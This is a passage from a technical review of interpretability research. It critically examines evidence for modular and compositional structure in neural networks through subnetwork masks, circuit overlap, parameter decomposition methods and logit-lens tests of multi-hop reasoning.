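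Lepori and colleagues interpret the number-contact result as evidence of a small, modular subnetwork for "contact" and a more diffuse one for "number". The mask sizes don't fit this interpretation well, because the "contact" mask was larger than the "number" mask in two of the three ResNet50 networks. The "contact" masks kept about 42%, 4% and 32% of the weights available to them, while the "number" masks kept about 1%, 9% and 1%.

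The result could also mean that "contact" is more fragile than "number". If almost any damage harms "contact" more, removing the "contact" subnetwork will produce the predicted pattern, and removing the "number" subnetwork won't. Removing random sets of weights of the same size would test this. Fragility can't explain the inside-number result, where removing either subnetwork harmed its own subtask more than the other one.

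The masks for some subtasks were also more reproducible than others. For one ResNet50 trained on inside-number, Lepori and colleagues trained three masks per subtask and measured their overlap as the number of weights in all three divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was at least 96% in every layer for "inside" and ranged from 13% to 52% for "number". The overlap between the two subtasks was lower in every layer, at 3% to 32%.

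Pretraining made the language results more consistent. When BERT-Small started from weights already trained on general text, removing a subnetwork more reliably hurt performance on its subtask, and repeated searches gave more similar results. ResNet50 showed no clear benefit from pretraining, but Lepori and colleagues pretrained it without labels on pictures from the same three tasks, not on a large general collection. The contrast may therefore come from the pretraining data rather than from a difference between language and vision.

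### Masks on untrained networks

Choosing which weights to remove is a kind of training. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that a network with random weights can perform well once a mask removes some of them. A search for an "inside" subnetwork might therefore create an "inside" detector that the original network didn't have.

Lepori and colleagues tested this by training masks on untrained networks. As expected from the 2020 result, they found subnetworks that performed the target subtask better than the other one. For ResNet50, subnetworks from trained networks were not significantly more selective than these on any of the six subtasks. Finding a selective subnetwork is therefore not evidence that training produced a module.

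In seven of the ten sets of ResNet50 and BERT-Small results that Lepori and colleagues plotted, the complement scores of trained networks differed significantly from those of untrained ones. In untrained ResNet50 networks, removing the subnetwork left accuracy at chance on both tests. In untrained BERT-Small networks, the complement often did better on the target test, the opposite of what a compositional network should do. The three sets without a significant difference were both subtasks of inside-contact and "number" in number-contact. Inside-contact, the task they used to introduce the method, thus provides no significant evidence of modular structure in ResNet50.

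A significant difference from an untrained network isn't always evidence for composition either. For the verb subtask, the trained BERT-Small networks differed strongly from the untrained ones, but the trained networks' complement score wasn't significantly different from zero. The difference probably arose because the untrained networks' scores were in the wrong direction.

The comparison also favours the trained networks because of how Lepori and colleagues chose the settings for mask training. For each network and subtask, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and the layer where masking begins. Among the settings that produced a subnetwork with at least 90% accuracy on its own subtask, they picked the one with the best complement score on validation data, and reported the same score on test data. The results therefore describe how modular each network looks under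 its most favourable settings. They trained three new masks with the chosen settings, which reduces the role of luck but would not correct for settings that consistently exaggerate the score.

For the untrained networks, Lepori and colleagues reused the settings they had selected for the trained networks, to keep the two conditions as similar as possible. As a result, only the trained networks had settings chosen to suit them. A fairer control would search the same 24 settings separately for each untrained network and select the best by the same score.

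Even then, untrained networks would be a limited control, because they have never learned the task and there is little ability for their complements to preserve. Testing them can show whether mask training alone produces the predicted pattern, but not what score a trained network with a lookup solution would get.

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the evidence from Csordás and colleagues and from Lepori and colleagues as mixed, but the two studies are compatible. Lepori and colleagues tested for specialisation, meaning whether two subtasks use different weights. They didn't test for reuse, meaning whether the "inside" subnetwork from one task also works in another. Csordás and colleagues had found specialisation without reuse.

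### Overlap between related tasks

If a network reuses its parts, related tasks should share some of them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this with ten operations on strings of symbols. For the string A B C, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C and "reverse" returns C B A. They trained one transformer with 58 million parameters on all ten operations and their combinations, then looked for each operation's circuit, which is the part of the network responsible for it.

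They used continuous sparsification but masked activations instead of weights, replacing each masked activation with its average value on that operation. They trained the masks to reproduce the full network's output, and each circuit did this well for its own operation. To check the method, they built four small transformers with known circuits, and it recovered every neuron.

The "echo", "repeat" and "swap" circuits could also copy strings, while the "copy" circuit couldn't do the other operations. This fits the idea that the larger circuits contain a copying part. But similar operations often have similar outputs, which can inflate the scores. On "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, the "copy" circuit's agreement with the full network was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.01 at the positions where the two operations require different symbols.

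Mondorf and colleagues also measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of activations they share by the number in at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while "reverse", "swap" and "shift" (which moves the first symbol to the end) scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another. For comparison, two random masks the size of the "copy" and "repeat" circuits, which kept about 13% and 20% of activations, would score about 0.09.

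The random-mask baseline is probably too low. The "copy" circuit kept most of the activations where the decoder reads from the encoder and almost none in the rest of the decoder. If other circuits concentrate in the same places, they will overlap more than random masks even if they share no function. Shuffling each mask within its layers would give a better baseline. Overlap also didn't correspond closely to shared ability. The "reverse", "swap" and "shift" circuits overlapped strongly but did worse on one another's operations than other circuits did.

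Two circuits can overlap even if the network never learned to reuse components across tasks. *Double-Scoring* (2026) trained masks for several medical image tasks on one small network with fixed random weights, and the masks for related tasks overlapped substantially.

In larger language models, even circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, mainly in models with two to four billion parameters. They found circuits by estimating how much each component contributed to the answer. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the main parts of a transformer, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one estimation method and 5.4 with another.

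Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from example to example. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate a task and single neurons are too fine to describe it.

Their comparison of the two estimation methods suggests that the search strongly affects overlap. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

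A circuit found on one version of a task can also fail on another version. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants, such as the same question with different wording or subject matter. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Overlap between the two circuits poorly predicted transfer, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

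Finally, two tasks that share a component may use it for different purposes. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention head may respond to different facts in different tasks, and that its output may affect later components differently.

### Joining subnetworks

A stricter test of reuse is to combine parts and see whether the combination can do something new. Mondorf and colleagues merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation in either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", but the merged circuit got 78% of examples right. Merging the "swap" and "repeat" circuits gave 56% accuracy on "reverse", compared with 27% and 12% separately. However, this merged circuit had zero accuracy on "repeat", compared with 86% for the "repeat" circuit alone.

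Mondorf and colleagues take the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. But "echo" isn't a combination of repeating and reversing, so the merged circuit can't have gained it by carrying out one operation after the other. Merging circuits restores more of the full network, which performs "echo" almost perfectly, so any sufficiently large set of extra activations might have helped. Adding random sets of the same size instead would show whether the second circuit contributed anything specific.

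*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) combined 39 circuits from HuBERT, a speech model. Each circuit detected one vowel or consonant. Merging their masks directly worked poorly because circuits that kept 15–20% of the weights dominated those that kept 2–3%, and because a weight that helped one circuit could harm another. *CircuitTree* therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix at a time, accepting a merge only if every circuit still worked almost as well as before.

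The result was one shared module for vowels and one for consonants. A separate circuit determined whether the vowel or the consonant came first, and the system put the two predicted sounds in that order. It transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits ran separately. At least some of the circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices. But the algorithm shares a matrix whenever the circuits still work with one another's weights, so this figure doesn't measure how much HuBERT itself reuses. The researchers also supplied the rule that the syllable transcriber uses to combine the sounds.

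*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) came closer to testing reuse in a sequence of steps. Shi and colleagues trained small networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two seven-bit numbers, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. They found each subnetwork by removing one weight at a time and keeping the weights whose removal most affected the relevant answer. Each subnetwork largely preserved its own computation and did worse on the others.

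Part of this selectivity is automatic. Each computation has its own outputs, so a weight leading to the multiplication outputs can't affect the addition answer. Such a weight gets a score of zero, and the addition mask always removes it. Under that mask, the answers to all the other computations are constant, whatever the hidden layers do.

The measurements inside the hidden layers don't have this problem. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each important weight's effect was on one computation, with higher scores meaning more specialisation. By the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first hidden layer remained much less specialised. So sparsity seems to encourage specialisation in later layers while earlier layers remain shared.

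Shi and colleagues then chained the subnetworks without retraining them. To compute a(a + b), they found a + b with the addition subnetwork, rounded its output to bits, and fed the result into the multiplication subnetwork together with a. They also computed a² and ab separately and added them. With stronger sparsity penalties, both methods matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b).

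The chain shows that the extracted parts work outside their original setting, but the researchers did the routing, which Csordás and colleagues identified as the difficult part. Two lookup tables would also work in such a chain, and they wouldn't need to be very large, because two seven-bit numbers have only 16,384 possible combinations. The chain also doesn't show that the original network uses its own adder to compute a(a + b). To test that, one could remove the weights that seem to matter only for addition and a(a + b), then check whether a(a + b) fails while a² still works.

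## Splitting weights without naming the subtasks first

Researchers can only train a mask for a subtask they have thought of. If a network divides the task differently, the masks may miss its actual parts. Other methods divide the weights first, then compare the resulting parts with subtasks.

### Cutting the network into clusters

An early approach treats the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) took the absolute size of each weight as the strength of its edge and looked for groups of units with strong edges inside the group and weak edges leaving it. Their score, the normalised cut, is low when the network splits cleanly into such groups. It is the strength of the edges leaving each group divided by the summed strength of the edges at the group's units, added up over all groups.

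A network with a few large weights and many small ones can be easy to divide, regardless of what it has learned. Filan and colleagues therefore also scored networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. Trained networks typically divided more cleanly than randomly initialised ones, and often more cleanly than shuffled ones.

Beating the shuffle shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but the arrangement may be unrelated to subtasks. Units that respond to the same corner of a picture have strong edges to the same pixels, so they can form a cluster even if they compute unrelated things. The edges also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a unit sets negative numbers to zero, multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change any output, but it may change the best cut.

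A grouping with a normalised cut of zero may still not match the subtasks. In the shared-part code for the four coloured shapes, suppose each hidden unit connects only to the output for its own word. These connections form four separate pairs. Grouping red with blue and circle with square gives a normalised cut of zero, but so does grouping red with circle and blue with square. Only the first grouping matches the subtasks, and the edges provide no basis for choosing it over the second.

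In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod and colleagues therefore tested what the clusters do. They measured importance (how much the network's performance depends on a cluster) and coherence (how consistently a cluster's units respond to the same input features). Clusters found from the weights alone often scored better on these measures than random groups of units.

A lookup code could pass both tests. Its "red circle" and "red square" units both respond to red things, so they form a coherent cluster, and removing them ruins the answers for every red picture. But the network has no red unit that it uses for both shapes.

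In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used tasks with a known structure, including true-or-false functions built from a hierarchy of simpler ones. They pruned units and weights during training and recovered the hierarchy from the connections that remained. Because pruning helps shape the network, the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have produced the same modules.

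### Writing the weights as a sum

Clustering puts each unit in one group, although a unit may take part in several computations. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weights themselves. It treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of parameter components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component can change any weight in any layer, and several components can contribute to the same weight. There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements:

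- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights. Otherwise they could describe a different network that happens to give the same outputs.
- **Minimality.** The network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each component involves as little machinery as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

These methods measure simplicity mainly by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction, and each additional rank adds another such pair of directions.

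Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. These estimates are the attributions.
2. Keep the components with the largest attributions, up to a fixed number k, and set the rest to zero.
3. Run the network again with only those components.
4. Adjust all the components to reduce three losses.

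The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs in steps 1 and 3. The simplicity loss is the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, so this sum is a smooth substitute for rank.

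Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. Usually only a few inputs are active at once, so the network can store five directions in two dimensions. The expected components are the five columns of the first weight matrix, one per input. The method found all five, whereas standard matrix factorisation could find at most two because the matrix has rank two.

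Another network had to compute x + r(x) for 100 separate inputs using only 50 hidden units, where r sets negative numbers to zero. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though the functions shared units. When Braun and colleagues removed random halves of the components, the error rose only a little if the components for the active inputs remained, and much more if those components were removed. Some components also partly computed the function for a second input. This problem was worse in a version with the 50 units spread over two layers.

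### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified several problems with this method. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers must choose k, the number of active components, which they wouldn't normally know. Gradient-based estimates of what the network needs can also be badly wrong.

For example, suppose two components contribute a and b to a network that outputs min(a + b, 1), and both contributions equal 1. Changing either one slightly has no effect, so both get an attribution of zero. But removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

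The stochastic method replaces attributions with a direct test. It gives each component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input, then multiplies the component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays. One with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, and the network's output should stay the same whichever unimportant components shrink and by how much. In the example, if both components had an importance of 0, the masked contributions would add up to less than 1 half the time, and the output would be wrong. If either has an importance of 1, the output is always right.

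To save memory, Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, to be grouped into full components later. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts its importance from how strongly the input activates it. Training reduces four losses:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents;
- the change in output when random masks apply to every layer;
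- the change in output when they apply to one layer at a time;
- the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, which keeps importances low.

The newer method drops the penalty on weight size that had made the old components too small. The table compares each column of the first weight matrix with its closest match in the decomposition, by direction (cosine similarity) and length (as a ratio). A perfect match scores 1 on both.

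| Toy network | Attribution-based: direction, length | Stochastic: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units, extra identity layer | fails | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units, extra identity layer | fails | 1.000, 1.031 |

The identity layer passes its input on unchanged. It tests whether a method wrongly splits one shared operation into a separate part for each input. With five inputs and two hidden units, the stochastic method correctly used two of the 20 available subcomponents for this layer.

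The two methods split the output matrix of the network that computes 100 functions with 50 units differently. The attribution-based method had split it into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together for every input, which suggests one shared operation of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a poor choice of k. But they were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the output matrix is weaker evidence for the new method than the toy networks in the table.

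When the penalty on importance was too strong, the stochastic method also split the shared operation into roughly one subcomponent per function, producing parts that weren't really in the network. The same group later traced most of this splitting to a flaw that let masks fall below zero.

### Searching for the most harmful removal

Random removals test how well a decomposition does on average, but it can still fail badly when particular combinations of components are removed. Suppose 100 unimportant components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with 50 of each. Their effects cancel when all are present. Under random masks, the total typically differs from zero by about 0.03. Removing only the negative components raises the total to 0.5.

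In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained decompositions with random masks alone and could still find masks that made the network's output worse than random. Their adversarial method therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging masks, while training adjusts the subcomponents to limit that damage.

The example also shows why an unlimited search would be too strict a test. A network that packs many computations into few units always has some small interference between them, and a search tailored to one input can add it all up. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same random-number settings r for a whole batch of inputs, so it has to exploit systematic faults.

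They also found subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input activated them positively or negatively. The old importance penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one subcomponent that matters at 500 positions in a text as for two that matter at 250 each. The new frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's position count s by log₂(1 + s), which gives about 4,480 for the single subcomponent and 3,990 for the pair.

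The full method has five losses: the change in output under adversarial masks, the change under random masks, the importance penalty, the frequency penalty, and a penalty on any part of the original weights that the subcomponents leave out. The method treats this leftover part as unimportant for every input, so the masks can remove it too.

The changes across the three methods are easiest to compare side by side:

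| Method | How it decides what an input needs | Main fault it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | gradients rank the components, and the top k stay | – |
| Stochastic | a learned importance must survive random removals | unreliable gradients, a fixed k, shrunken weights |
| Adversarial | a learned importance must also survive a search for harmful removals | rare combinations that ruin the output |

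### Results on a language model

The adversarial method allowed Bushnaq and colleagues to decompose a small but complete language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out those that convert words to and from vectors. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text.

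They measured how well the decomposed model predicted text without the leftover part of the weights. Lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of the original model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
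| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

At any one position, about 2% of the subcomponents in use approximate the model reasonably well, but the approximation loses much of what the model learned late in training.

The decomposition is also only partly robust to adversarial masks. The difference from the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs.

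Many subcomponents had recognisable triggers. One was active on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most subcomponents in the attention layers were spread across several heads, so a method that treats each head as a unit would have missed them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that mattered for completing emoticons. Changing the subcomponent's output made the model more likely to put "o" after a colon. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also did this, with fewer side effects than the edit. The researchers chose this case because few subcomponents seemed to deal with emoticons. The result therefore shows that some subcomponents can be edited separately, but not how common this is.

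### A version based on activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a different approach to larger models. Their method trains a kind of sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and pairs each of its features with one rank-one weight component, which is switched on when the feature is active. Training reduces the error in reconstructing both the activations and the weight matrix's output, and it limits how many features can be active.

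They compared methods on a single weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. A language model received five texts, four in which one component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with those from the adversarial method. The average overlap between the sets of words that activate two components was also lower with their method, at 0.03 compared with 0.44.

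The adversarial method had done much better on its original four-layer model, where its subcomponents were about as easy to recognise as those from activation-based methods. Cao and colleagues suggest that it struggles in deeper models because most of its training signal comes from the final output.

Cao and colleagues' method gives up some important safeguards. It doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, or to be removable in any combination. They tried adding these requirements, but the effects were mixed or negative. Recognisable triggers and low overlap also don't rule out a lookup table, because a component that is active only for one stock phrase would do very well on both.

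### One component per input

Bushnaq and colleagues describe how a decomposition could be a pure lookup table. Each input would have its own component, which produces the right output by itself and is marked as important for that input only. A final component, marked as never important, would make the components sum to the original weights. Keeping just the important component would then give a perfect output every time.

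The smallest case is a network with a single weight of 6 and four inputs. The correct decomposition is one component of 6. The lookup version has four components of 6, one per input, plus a leftover of −18. Both decompositions add up to 6 and use one component for each input.

The attribution-based losses don't distinguish between these if the attributions select one of the components of 6. The method removes everything else, including the leftover, and the simplicity loss counts only active components. Limiting the number of components prevents a table with an entry for every input in a large dataset, but it doesn't prevent the method from splitting one operation into several special cases.

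Random masks distinguish the lookup version from the correct decomposition. In the lookup version, three components of 6 and the leftover can each be included to any degree. The masked weight averages 6 with a standard deviation of 6, so the output is usually far off. The correct decomposition always gives a weight of exactly 6. An adversarial search would find the lookup version's extremes directly, at −12 and 24.

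The frequency penalty, however, is lower for the lookup version. One component used four times has a penalty of 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 9.3, while four components used once each have a total penalty of 4. Only the tests that remove components therefore protect against the lookup version, and they have to outweigh the frequency penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this balance by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas activation-based methods used almost every feature available, regardless of the total. This is good evidence that the adversarial method doesn't keep splitting operations just because more subcomponents are available.

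They also report that 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% for one of the activation-based methods. This is weaker evidence, because the subcomponents may have few close matches at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the best matches between rank-one matrices had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. It was 0.01 before training, so the runs do produce somewhat similar results, but several quite different decompositions may fit the same network.

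A flexible importance predictor could also produce trivial fits. In the language model experiment, the predictor was a transformer whose stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being explained. If its importances served directly as masks, it could do part of the task by choosing which components to switch on. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on such masks gives almost perfect reconstruction without capturing more of the model's computation. Random and adversarial masks limit this, because the predictor can keep a component on but can't force it off. The gates in Cao and colleagues' method switch components both on and off, so this limit doesn't apply.

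### Matching components to subtasks

A network that is a lookup table should still pass all these tests. In the lookup code for coloured shapes, each picture activates one hidden unit, so removing any combination of the other three units' outgoing weights doesn't change the answer. A good decomposition will therefore find four components, one for each picture. In the shared-part code, it will find components for red, blue, circle and square, and each picture will need two of them.

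So the evidence for compositional structure has to come from how the network reuses the components, not from a successful decomposition alone. If the structure is compositional, the blue component on the grid should matter for every blue picture and no others. The components found from data without blue circles should also be enough to handle blue circles.

A subtask may need more than one subcomponent, so researchers also have to group the subcomponents. In the toy networks they could do this by eye, because they knew what to expect. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that merges subcomponents when this shortens the description of which ones each input needs. A setting, α, controls the penalty for larger groups. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents merge at α = 1 if each is important on at least 13% of the inputs where the other is, and at α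 = 10 the threshold is 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups.

Grouping subcomponents by co-occurrence can also produce groups that reflect correlations in the data rather than the structure of the network. If nearly all the circles in the data are blue, the blue and circle subcomponents will usually be important together, and the algorithm may merge them even though the network can use them separately. Balancing the combinations of color and shape in the dataset avoids this.

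The strongest test would use networks known to share a part or duplicate it. Csordás and colleagues' networks for computing two sums would be a good choice, since they had learned addition twice. A decomposition should find separate components for the two sums in those networks, and the same components for both sums in a network built to send them through one adder.

Cao and colleagues have made a start by applying their method to a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the circuit's steps, such as detecting the repeated name and directing attention away from it. Cao and colleagues found components that match these steps, without using the steps as labels in training. Showing that the same components carry out these steps in other tasks would be evidence of reuse.

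### A score that useless weights can raise

All the decomposition methods treat a component as unimportant if removing it changes nothing. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, use a score that can give credit for the same result. They studied picture-drawing networks like the one for the Picbreeder skull. To score a network, they add a fixed amount to one non-zero weight at a time, usually 0.5, and a vision-language model judges whether the picture still shows the same object. The score is the fraction of weights that pass:

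score = weights that preserve the object / all non-zero weights.

The idea is that in a well-organised network, a small change should, for example, open the skull's mouth without destroying the skull. Do and colleagues compared several pruning methods. Their own, which removes units that respond almost identically, scored between 0.05 and 0.28, depending on the picture and the optimiser. Three standard methods scored 0. The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture.

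But a weight that has no effect also preserves the object. Suppose a network has 343 non-zero weights, of which 62 pass, for a score of 0.18. Then add some units with 1,000 incoming weights in total and no outgoing connections. These units don't change the picture, so all the new weights pass and the score rises to 1,062/1,343, or 0.79.

Do and colleagues exclude weights that equal zero, which removes pruned connections, but they report no control for non-zero weights that have no effect. Such weights appear in their own proof, where a compositional solution uses a few units and leaves the rest inactive, with weights that can vary freely without affecting the loss. Differences between pruning methods, or between depths, could therefore partly reflect how many of these weights remain.

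The judge's instructions also conflict with the main text, which counts "yes" as meaning that the object is preserved. The published prompt asks whether the picture shows a meaningful change, so "yes" would mean the opposite. Do and colleagues don't explain how they converted the answers. If they counted "yes" replies to this prompt, useless weights would fail, but weights that wreck the whole picture would pass.

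A better score would require that changing a weight visibly alters some part of the picture while leaving the object recognisable. Researchers could first discard every weight whose change barely affects the pixels, then report the score for the rest along with the number discarded. Even then, a weight that changes only the mouth would be evidence of a separate part but not of reuse. To show reuse, researchers would need to find a part that the network uses in more than one place.

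## Testing whether the network computes the intermediate result

On the grid of coloured shapes, a network can work out colour and shape in parallel. Other tasks have an order because one subtask depends on the other's answer. To give the birth year of a book's author, you would first identify the author and then recall their birth year. If x is the book's title, f maps a title to its author, and g maps a person to their birth year, the answer is y = g(f(x)). For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, f(x) is John Boyne and y is 1971.

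A network can answer 1971 without representing John Boyne. It may have stored a year for each title, which is the step-by-step version of the lookup code. Researchers can use masks and weight decompositions to look for the parts of the network that compute f and g. They can also look for the intermediate variable f(x) while the network produces its answer.

### Shortcuts and the compositionality gap

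A right answer is weak evidence that the network took both steps, because the training text may have mentioned x and y together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared in the same training documents, or because the United States is a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

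Another control is to use invented facts, which rules out memorised shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

A model can also know both steps and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on 18 tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). Some tasks were factual, such as going from a book, song or film to a birth year, or from a landmark to a country's capital. Others were to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, compute (x + 10) × 2, or remove a word's last letter and reverse the rest. Each prompt had ten solved examples followed by a new input, and the model had to answer immediately.

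They tested f, g and the composition separately. The gap is how often the model gets the final answer wrong on examples where it gets every step right on its own. For the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with no improvement after 70 billion. Models that write out their reasoning had smaller gaps. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini's was 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

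Some of this gap may come from difficulty inferring the task rather than difficulty with composition. The prompts didn't state the task, so a model had to work out from ten pairs of titles and years that it should give the author's birth year. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size but didn't disappear.

### Decoding each layer into words

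To produce a word, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers. If "John" gets one of the highest scores halfway through the network, the activations there contain some information related to the author's name.

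Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the token with the highest score, ½ for the second and ⅒ for the tenth. They used the highest value across all layers and all token positions in the question as their measure of how strongly the intermediate variable was present.

This measure can produce false positives and false negatives. It uses only the first token of each name, so a high rank for "John" doesn't distinguish John Boyne from any other John. The rank can also be low when the network represents the author, because the output matrix may not translate that representation into his name.

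Even a correct decoding doesn't show that later layers use the result. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether LLaMA-2 models compute the intermediate result and whether they use it, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first swapped the song for another, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the decoded score for Stevie Wonder's name was higher with the original song. In the later layers it was higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They then changed the activations to raise that score. If the model uses the name, its output should move closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and this happened 60% of the time.

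Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 70% and 60% would both succeed 42% of the time, so the averages are no evidence that the first step leads to the second. The evidence was much stronger for some of the 52 types of question. For up to 23% of the types, both tests succeeded for more than 80% of prompts.

### Two patterns in Llama 3 3B

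Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to examples where Llama 3 3B got both steps and the composition right. Twelve of the 18 tasks had at least ten such examples.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found two patterns. When the model translated the opposite of a word such as "bogus" into Spanish, the English opposite ("authentic") rose through the ranking before the Spanish one ("auténtico") in nearly all examples. They call this pattern compositional. When the model went from a film to its director's birth year, the director's name almost never appeared. They call this pattern direct, or idiomatic. Similar tasks could show different patterns, as (x + 10) × 2 and (x + 100) × 2 did.

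Over all tasks, 82% of examples had a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe this distribution as bimodal, which suggests two distinct mechanisms. However, only ranks 3 to 10 fall between those cutoffs, out of about 128,000 possible ranks in Llama 3's vocabulary. If the ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clusters, about 88% of examples would still fall outside that range. The consistent differences between tasks are better evidence for two mechanisms than the 82% figure.

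The pattern had little to do with accuracy. Across tasks, the average strength of the intermediate variable explained 22% of the variance in accuracy (r² = 0.22), which isn't significantly different from zero with twelve tasks. When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled the tasks, the intermediate variable was clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones. Within individual tasks, though, it was often just as clear in wrong answers, so they attribute the pooled difference mainly to an uneven mix of tasks.

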